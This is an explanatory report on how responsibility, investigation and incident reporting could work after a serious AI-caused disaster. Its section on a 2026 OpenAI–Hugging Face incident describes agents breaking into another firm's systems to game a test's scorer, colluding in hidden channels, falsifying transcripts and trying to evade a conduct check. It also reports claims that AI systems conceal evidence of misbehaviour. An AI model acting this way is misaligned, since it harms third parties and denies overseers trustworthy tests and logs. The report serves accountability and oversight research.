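# Accountability and the repair of public trust after a serious AI-caused disaster

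## What has to be settled after an AI-caused disaster

After a disaster caused by an artificial intelligence (AI) system, accountability means finding out how it happened, deciding who is responsible, compensating the people it hurt and changing whatever allowed it. Most countries already have institutions for this, such as accident investigators, civil courts and public inquiries. Some have also used truth commissions, which document a pattern of past abuses, usually by a state or an armed group. Countries developed these institutions to deal with harm involving aircraft, factories, ministries and armies. As far as the public knows, no AI system in civilian use has caused a disaster, so nobody has yet had to use these institutions after one.

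An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An AI-caused disaster is an AI incident that kills many people or does damage on the scale of a major industrial accident. Official definitions differ a little. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) classes near misses as "hazards" and keeps "AI disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. That test is awkward because an event that killed a hundred people would be a disaster in a poor country but might not be one in a rich country. The paper also counts disruption of critical infrastructure as harm, so a blackout caused by an AI system would be an AI incident even if nobody died.

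This report discusses three kinds of organisation. The developer builds and trains the AI model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. The regulator is a public authority with power to set or enforce rules for either. One company is often both developer and deployer, as when a carmaker sells cars that run its own driving software.

An invented case will help keep them apart. A firm builds an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by taking actions of its own. A grid operator runs the agent on its electricity network after the regulator waives a test that it would normally require. The agent causes a blackout in which forty people die and losses reach $10 billion. Each part of the case is fairly ordinary, with a supplier, a customer and a regulator that made an exception.

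### The four tasks

Somebody first has to establish the facts. In the blackout, that means learning why the agent acted as it did, what the control room could see at the time, and whether the waived test would have caught the fault. The next task is to assign responsibility among the developer, the grid operator and the regulator, and among the people inside each. The families of the forty need compensation, as do the businesses and public services that suffered losses. Someone also has to change what failed, which could be the agent, the operator's procedures or the regulator's readiness to grant waivers.

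These tasks interfere with each other. An engineer who fears prosecution has good reason to tell investigators as little as possible. A quick settlement pays the families but may also close off access to the files. To prevent a second blackout, the developer may patch the agent before anyone has preserved the version that failed.

An inquiry can also secure agreement on the facts by treating people leniently. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to blame individuals, and one of its co-chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have split the commission. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, called this calculation understandable but thought it had serious drawbacks, because later decision-makers learn too little from an account that omits individual responsibility.

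### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

"Responsible" can mean several things, and people arguing after a disaster often switch between meanings. People are causally responsible if they contributed to the outcome, whatever they knew or intended. Blame is a moral judgement that someone acted wrongly and had no adequate excuse. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing wrong. Accountability is having to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.

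In the blackout, these could each fall on a different party. The agent is a cause, but blaming software achieves nothing. The grid operator might owe damages even if its staff followed every procedure. The official who waived the test might deserve blame but owe no damages, if the law protects public authorities from suit. And the head of the developer might have to face a parliamentary committee within weeks, long before anyone knows whether the firm was at fault.

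### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson described the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the whole group. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to examine individuals more closely.

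According to the later essay, a person is morally responsible for an outcome to the extent that their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The first condition is easy to meet, and many people will meet it. How much responsibility each of them bears depends on how far they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

Thompson then considers the excuses that people in organisations tend to offer, including "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". The official who waived the grid test might well say this, and it might be true. But if it excuses that official, it also excuses every colleague who would have signed instead, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson avoids this by counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act.

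Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. People who say they had no choice usually did have choices, but unpleasant ones. For example, a regulator under pressure to keep electricity cheap may have had to let the AI agent onto the grid, but it could still have required a manual fallback.

This takes the search for individuals a long way, but Thompson concedes that the combined faults of every engineer, manager and official may still look small beside forty deaths. Thompson's remedy, called design responsibility, is to name particular people in advance whose job is to watch the organisation's structure and get its defects fixed, so that everyone knows whom to ask after a failure. Those overseers must be independent and must also know the organisation well, and these requirements conflict. The conflict is likely to be severe for AI, since the people who understand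 a model best usually work for the firm that built it.

### The responsibility gap

The problem of many hands can arise without computers. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a different problem, caused by machines that learn. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the user by specifying in the operating manual what the machine will do. The user is then responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

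A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour depends partly on what it has learned since it left the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a missed meeting and a considerable loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this behaviour and cannot promise to remove such errors, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using these machines, which is unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

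Matthias's argument works better for blame than for anything else. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a court can order a firm to pay without finding that anyone could have foreseen the accident. The argument also sets the standard of foresight too high. Thompson's reply to executives who plead ignorance is that they only needed to foresee that mistakes of that kind were probable, not the specific act. By that standard, the developer of a grid agent could perhaps not have predicted the exact commands that brought the network down, but it could certainly have predicted that the agent would sometimes make mistakes and that mistakes on a power grid can kill people.

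In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that harm caused by AI leaves an abundance of responsible parties, where Matthias sees none. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame but still owes the parents an explanation, because the driver caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. When AI does the driving, many parties meet the same two conditions, including the software engineers, the testers and the company that ran the vehicle. This kind of answerability demands less than accountability, since it needs no body with the power to punish. It also brings back the problem of many hands, because a dozen people who all owe an explanation can each wait for someone else to give it.

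A real accountability gap does open when nobody can find a responsible person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), imagines an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and then does harm. The paper borrows a solution from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it if the owner can't be reached. A court might likewise seize the agent's funds. Unlike a ship, though, the agent may be worth nothing by the time anyone finds it. The blackout case does not need this remedy because both firms have addresses and bank accounts.

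### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility for a disaster is hard to assign, some of it tends to fall on whoever was closest to the events. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame in a way that protects the technology's reputation.

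The first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix it. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic faults, but even it wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the incident minor if people had not failed.

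Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when the plane needed to descend. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

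American news coverage focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". Elish points to an earlier cause in the certification rules, which counted the autopilot as working correctly as long as it gave the pilot the specified time to take over. It had done so, which left the pilot as the only component that could have malfunctioned.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish argues that this was because the harm came to light only after months of inquiry and because the technicians could not see that the machine was malfunctioning.

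Everyone notices a blackout at once, by contrast, and wants to know by evening who is to blame. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the city's police chief pointed to the safety driver within days. An engineer in the grid control room who had a few minutes and an override switch is likely to be blamed in the same way. Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame for failures of systems they had little control over. Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, though, and relied heavily on American press coverage, so they show that this happens but not how often.

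### What has followed AI incidents so far

The source for frequencies is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI harms, inspired by the databases that helped make flying safer. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents it held in March 2025, with 4,743 attached reports. They sorted the incidents by who was harmed and by whether the developer and deployer were known and, if so, whether they were the same organisation. They then closely read the 48 incidents in which the database's editors had tagged at least one report as a response.

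The editors meant the "response" tag for official public acknowledgements by the developer or deployer, but only five of the 163 reports with the tag fit that definition. The others recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators, or quoted a company that had spoken only because a journalist or regulator asked. Companies that spoke only when asked often blamed somebody else. When an algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. In the five official responses, the companies said almost nothing about what they had learned or would do differently.

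Richards and colleagues expected a known culprit to make a response more likely, but found no sign of this. Incidents in which one company was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which both were unknown made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response. Most of this last group involved deepfakes, meaning AI-made images or recordings that pass for real. After fake nude pictures of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised, police investigated and legislators promised new laws, even though nobody had identified the maker.

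The shortfall for single-company cases is about six incidents out of 48, which could be due to chance. The excess for unknown culprits is much larger, but it measures other people's outcry rather than whether a culprit gave an account. The safer reading is that knowing who did it is not enough, and that pressure makes the difference. Legislators had held the company to account in three of the seven single-company cases where users were harmed and there was a response. Microsoft responded to the harm to users of its chatbot Tay with a blog post, but opened an official probe within a month when it had harmed an organisation.

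One pattern in the database also runs counter to Elish's argument. When Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, journalists criticized the company, not the drivers.

The researchers acknowledge that the sample is badly skewed. The database relies on press reports, nearly all in English, and the press favors surprising and controversial stories. A few volunteers submitted a large share of the entries. The percentages therefore describe only the database, not AI harm in general.

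A second study, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), checked 480 incidents from the same database, dated 2020 to 2026, against duties in the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary framework from the American standards agency NIST. In 77.1% of incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires once a system is in use. Where the duty to report serious incidents applied, it found no evidence of a report in 82.9% of cases. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators discovered 95% of the incidents. Organisations recalled, suspended or withdrew something in 57.5% of cases, mostly in reaction to events.

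These figures need careful interpretation because software did the coding, largely by searching news reports for keywords, and those reports may not mention monitoring that took place. The EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024, so many of the incidents predate the duties in question.

Mumtaz and colleagues report that organisations complied at least partly with the monitoring duty in 87.5% of the incidents they detected themselves, against 5.3% of the rest. This result is partly circular, because the method of detection was itself one of the signs of compliance. The study still supports the conclusion that when AI failures become public, the public record seldom contains the evidence an investigator would want. Everyone would notice a blackout, for example, but the logs of what the agent did in the weeks before it might emerge only through a whistleblower.

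### The scale of harm so far

The number of recorded AI incidents is rising fast. The latest count in the AI Incident Database is 1,697. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project with government funding, collects reports of AI systems that escape their users' control, lie or ignore instructions. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). These are reports, and the count does not show how much harm resulted. Many more people now use AI agents, which may explain some of the increase.

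Except in war, deaths involving AI have mostly come one or a few at a time. Tesla crashes are the most familiar kind and account for 41 of the incidents that Richards and colleagues examined. Matthew Petti's opinion piece in Reason, *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026), argues that AI already kills through the software that armed forces use for surveillance and targeting. Those deaths raise urgent questions of their own, but they follow from a decision to use force, whereas a grid operator does not decide to black out a city.

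Anyone preparing for a civilian AI disaster therefore has to draw on smaller AI incidents and on disasters that did not involve AI. Industrial accidents have tested liability and prosecution at full scale, failed government computer systems have tested public inquiries, and political transitions have tested truth commissions and amnesties. The AI incidents, including the one involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, give some idea of how developers behave when something goes wrong.

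Applying methods from aircraft and industrial accidents to AI disasters has risks, mainly because of two differences. First, a developer can alter an AI system within hours, even from another country and with good intentions, so investigators may not find it as it was at the time of the disaster, as they would an aircraft's wreckage. Second, a model that brought down one power grid may still be running on several others, so it could endanger more people, unlike a burnt-out factory.

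## Independent investigation of the causes

Aviation has the best-developed method of finding out why a disaster happened. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that neither regulates airlines nor prosecutes anyone, takes charge of the evidence and works out the cause. Its safety investigations aim to prevent a repeat and do not assign blame. Many other countries have similar bodies, and Annex 13 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a 1944 treaty, sets common rules for them.

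The United States has no independent body to investigate AI accidents. The closest substitute so far came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI let three outside researchers study how its agents had broken into another firm's systems. The researchers learned a good deal, but they worked under terms that no air crash investigator would accept.

### From the first call to the recommendations

An airline has to notify the US National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where the accident happened normally runs the investigation, so neither the airline nor the manufacturer chooses the investigator. That country notifies the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, as well as the airline's home country, and each may send a representative.

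The airline must preserve the wreckage and all its records until the board takes custody of them. Investigators can inspect the site, copy files and issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. An on-call team of specialists sets out within hours and splits into groups, each covering one subject, such as the engines or air traffic control.

The software equivalent of wreckage is the exact version of the model that failed, along with its instructions and logs. Preserving these need not delay repairs. In the blackout case, the developer could seal a copy of the failed agent and patch the versions running on other grids the same day. But if the developer alone decided what to preserve, it might keep only what it considers relevant.

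The NTSB is a small agency and can't employ an expert on every engine, so it brings in organisations that can help establish the facts and designates them as "parties". These are typically the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, is a party to every air crash inquiry. The parties lend technical staff, who work under the NTSB's investigator in charge. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties can propose conclusions at the end, but they do not help write the board's analysis.

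A weakness of this arrangement is that the manufacturer helping to find the fault may soon be sued over it. The research institute RAND, which studied the party system for the NTSB in the late 1990s, warned about this conflict of interest and advised the board to make more use of independent experts. The conflict would probably be worse with AI. An airline, an engine maker and a union have different interests and can check each other's claims, but when one company both develops and deploys a model, nobody else in the investigation may understand it.

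Once the groups have finished, the NTSB publishes the factual record. Its staff then draft a report, and the board members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, vote on it. The report gives a "probable cause", often with contributing factors, and makes recommendations. The recommendations are not binding, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department and give reasons for any refusal. Under Annex 13, the final report should come out within a year if possible. Investigators can make urgent recommendations much sooner, which would matter a great deal if the model that caused a blackout were still running other grids.

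The NTSB has already used this method on an AI incident. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, the board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time the label changed. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the carmaker's emergency braking while the test system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

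The board's 2019 report still gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Elish's worry about moral crumple zones therefore applies even to a good investigation. But this investigation also documented the faults of Uber and Arizona, whereas the first news reports had mostly discussed the driver.

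### Why the report stays out of court

American law, at 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report, including the board's analysis and its finding of probable cause, in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The board's regulations exempt the investigators' factual reports, so families who sue can use the recorder data, measurements and maintenance records. Investigators may testify, but only about facts.

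One reason for the rule is that a jury might treat the probable cause as a verdict, although the board reaches it without the procedures that protect a defendant. Another is that the parties would cooperate less if the report could decide a lawsuit worth billions. They would send people to protect the company's legal position, and would fight over every sentence. Anyone can still be sued under the rule, but the families' lawyers have to prove the cause again with their own experts, which is expensive.

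It also does not protect anyone from prosecution. If the Attorney General decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the NTSB must hand the lead in the investigation to the FBI. Aviation addresses individual employees' fears separately, through a confidential reporting scheme that offers limited immunity.

For AI, facts and analysis would be harder to separate. A flight recorder gives the altitude as a number, whereas an agent's log can run to millions of words that somebody has to interpret. If an investigator writes that the grid agent "recognised that it had exceeded its instructions", that could be a fact from the log or one reading of an ambiguous passage. A law for AI would have to specify which material the courts may use. It could reasonably give them the logs and the results of any tests on the preserved model, and protect only the investigators' conclusions.

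### Chernobyl and borrowed evidence

Independent experts can still get the cause wrong if the organisation they are investigating supplies all their evidence. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. That August a Soviet delegation presented its account of the accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency. INSAG-1, the first report by the agency's panel of safety advisers, was based on that account and concluded that the operators had caused the accident through an extraordinary series of rule violations.

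In 1992 the panel revised its findings in INSAG-7, using later work by Soviet specialists. The control rods, meant to stop the reactor, had sections of graphite at their lower ends. When the rods entered the core from their highest position, the graphite briefly increased the reaction at the bottom. The operators' emergency shutdown may therefore have set off the final surge of power. Engineers had seen this effect at another Soviet plant in 1983, but the designers had neither corrected it nor made sure operators understood the danger. The reactor also tended to gain power as its cooling water turned to steam.

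INSAG-7 withdrew some of INSAG-1's charges against the operators, because the rules at the time had not forbidden everything they were blamed for. It still faulted them for taking the reactor into a dangerous state that nobody had analysed, with too few control rods in the core. But it gave much more weight to the reactor's design than INSAG-1 had, and it found a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including its regulators.

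The members of INSAG had no part in designing the reactor and no need to defend it, but their evidence came from the Soviet state, which had designed, run and regulated it. More than a dozen reactors of the same type were in service, so a mistake about the cause was dangerous. Insiders understood the fault much sooner than the outside world did, and Soviet engineers began to modify those reactors after the accident even though the official account blamed the operators.

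### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so this was an AI incident and not a disaster. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

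OpenAI then invited METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the team read came from the last week of that period.

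The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and how they reasoned. They did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how training had produced the behaviour, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were. The review also left out two related sets of events. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

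OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR could describe the terms of the engagement and state whether important material was missing. METR stated that, apart from gaps marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

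The team could not run the main model involved, an unreleased research system. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access either. The team also could not search OpenAI's records directly and had to request datasets. The first dataset, which the team used for two visits, was too small. It held about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR objected to the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader rule, which overlapped with the first set. This led METR to revise its report substantially. If OpenAI had held to the original plan of two days, the findings would have rested on less than a quarter of the transcripts the team eventually saw, all chosen by the company under investigation.

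Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR did not notice its AI assistants lying to it, but could not rule it out. One assistant mistakenly left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When an attacking agent disguised a malicious change as a routine one, the assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

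### What the review found, and what it could not ask

The first reports described an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR's review found that the agents were more interested in fooling the scoring system. Many had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended; they estimate that 30–40% of the targets could not be attacked in the required way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about ways to cheat. The agents that joined the attack recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway. They were trying to get round a check on their conduct, which OpenAI had never switched on.

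The team also tested its own evidence. It looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimated from this that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that METR found were obvious experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice. OpenAI saved the archive of messages only on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the archive but could not rule it out.

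METR does not know why a large fraction of the agents stopped simultaneously around the start of 12 July. The explanation may be mundane, such as a time limit, but an investigator with subpoena power could have demanded the records that would settle the question.

The main criticism is that the only outsiders known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, made this point in The Guardian, and Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports it. OpenAI also published its own account, which drew on METR's work, but METR did not see it beforehand or check its claims.

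METR concedes in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its awareness that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in affected its decisions about drafting and redaction. It nevertheless stands by its conclusions, says that OpenAI was very forthcoming, and regards the exercise as a strong precedent. METR needs OpenAI's permission to investigate inside the company, but the pressure does not seem to be financial. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*, so it can do without OpenAI's money.

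The comparison with Chernobyl is partly reassuring, because METR's team had raw records and used them to correct the version of events, whereas INSAG's experts began with a finished Soviet account. But METR's team could not investigate most of the questions that determine OpenAI's responsibility, such as whether its safeguards were adequate and why it took so long to notice. The report therefore covers the agents' conduct in much more detail than the company's.

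Some of this work came later, in October, when a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally. METR reports that they found several new weaknesses. The public learned something about the safeguards from this, but not how they had performed in July.

Anthropic also disclosed hacking incidents involving its agents, and at first missed a fourth. A company that reviews its own records can overlook an incident in good faith, and outsiders who see only the cases it has found will overlook it too. METR has since examined Anthropic as well. In October it reviewed what the company's August risk report said about misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In November it published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of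 the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public to take the assessment's conclusion on trust.

### The evidence an AI investigator needs

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what a thorough inquiry would require. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They need to interview staff and to have complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked. They should also be able to search the training data for earlier examples of the same conduct. METR would like to go further and test whether a model trained without parts of that data still misbehaves. This work could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing a narrower report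 first.

At OpenAI, the team eventually received the transcripts and spoke at some length with nine researchers. It could describe how the attack developed, but without access to the main model or the training data, it could not explain why the model was disposed to join in. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. This training might be an important cause, but the team had no mandate to investigate it.

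Investigators of an AI disaster could have one advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot fly a wrecked aircraft again. With a sealed copy of the grid agent, they could simulate the same evening a thousand times, with one instruction changed or one alarm restored. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because the same model can act differently from one run to the next and may behave better if it detects a test. Still, rerunning the model would be the most direct way to find out whether the test that the regulator waived would have caught the fault.

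Logs have to be stored where the agents cannot reach them. In October, METR argued that AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should therefore protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most sensitive systems. This problem is new to accident investigation. A fairly simple partial solution is for developers to send a second copy of the logs to a separate system that agents have no permission to change. They have to do this before an incident, because a lost log cannot be recreated.

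METR's list is mostly about the model. After the blackout, investigators would also need the e-mails about the waived test, the alarms in the control room, the contract between the two firms and the names of the people who approved the launch. In the Hugging Face case, the Senate has shown more interest in this kind of evidence about people and companies. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with answers due by 1 October. Hawley's subcommittee also invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that, according to Hawley, Altman declined.

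Developers can legitimately object that outsiders might leak their files. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the other they probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. An investigator holding a copy of a powerful unreleased model would be a far more attractive target. Working on the developer's premises, as METR did, reduces this danger, but the investigator should still decide what to examine.

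### Duties to report

An investigator cannot examine an incident that nobody has reported. Outsiders discovered nearly all the incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied, so voluntary reporting by companies is unreliable. Several laws now require developers to report incidents, although two of the five measures below were not fully in effect at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status |
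|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to delay the high-risk rules until at least December 2027 |
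| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| US guidance of October 2026 from NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Nobody is obliged to report | None | Voluntary |

The Hugging Face incident does not fit these laws well. In the EU, an incident is "serious" if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only the last of these categories could plausibly cover what happened to Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems in use and never adapted it when they added rules for the underlying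 models.

California's definition has a similar gap. It covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. This category does not require death or injury, but it does require a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automated scorer during a test of their hacking ability, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts.

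The blackout would be an easier case, because forty people died. But in both places the duty to report falls mainly on the developer, which may learn less about the event than the grid operator. California's law also treats the reports as confidential and gives the emergency office no investigators to send. One provision of Article 73 would help investigators by requiring the provider to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This is weaker than the duty to preserve aircraft wreckage, because the provider does not need the authorities' permission.

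Near misses matter at least as much as injuries, because they show what could go wrong while there is still time to fix it. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would include more of them. Three of its four triggers for a "critical safety incident" require no actual harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties.

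The usual division between safety and security could also cause problems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for the United States from nine safety-critical industries, but leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. That limit is sensible for a study, but a reporting system needs to cover both safety and security incidents, because the same event in July was a break-in for Hugging Face and a loss of control for OpenAI.

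### Proposals for a permanent investigator

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body modeled on the NTSB. It could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. To reassure developers, they would allow investigations only after clear triggers and limit each one to the incident that prompted it. The law would protect certain confidential information. Common Dreams reports that a single agency would have priority, so that developers did not face duplicate inquiries.

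Triggers for an investigation would be essential, given how many reports the Loss of Control Observatory collects every month. Limiting the investigation to the incident itself is more doubtful. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' earlier use of message boards during training may have been the most important clue, but METR's terms excluded it. An investigation "bound to the incident" should cover the incident's causes, however far back they go.

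Another design would give the work to a national security agency. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would let a government agency coordinate emergency containment of an incident and then obtain the information it needs to find the cause, for instance through extensive "black-box" access (querying a model without seeing its internal workings). Such an agency could act quickly and keep secrets, but it would later have to judge its own emergency response and might be reluctant to publish its findings.

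Congress is considering several other proposals. Senator Mark Warner's bill to track AI security and safety incidents would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board with a role in testing advanced models before their public release (U.S. Senate, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that in November, after a series of technology outages, members of both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents. None of these proposals is law yet.

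One U.S. precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022 to study major hacking incidents. Its members came from government and the technology industry. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the board, the security executive Tarah Wheeler said it should be a critical line of defence against Chinese and Russian cyberattacks. The board could not issue subpoenas, but it could still be blunt when a company cooperated. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its customers' e-mail, and called the company's security culture inadequate.

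In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who never finished their inquiry into Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. An executive order had created the board, so the administration did not need Congress to dismiss them.

Legislators should therefore write a new board's powers and its members' terms into law. That is necessary but may not be enough. The law allows a president to remove a member of the NTSB only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump dismissed its vice-chair in May 2025. The NTSB has kept working, perhaps because it has a permanent staff, a budget and nearly six decades of routine, all of which a new AI board would lack at the start.

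The investigating body would also need to be separate from whichever agency regulates AI. The NTSB could fault Arizona's oversight of Uber because the NTSB had played no part in it. If the regulator investigated the blackout, it would have to decide whether its own waiver had contributed to the forty deaths.

The practical requirements are less familiar but not very expensive. The computing that OpenAI gave METR was worth little compared with the cost of a disaster. A public investigator should pay for its own computing, and should check important findings with a model from a developer that is not under investigation. Developers would resist sending confidential transcripts to a competitor's model, so the investigator would probably have to run that model on its own secure machines.

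## Civil liability and compensation

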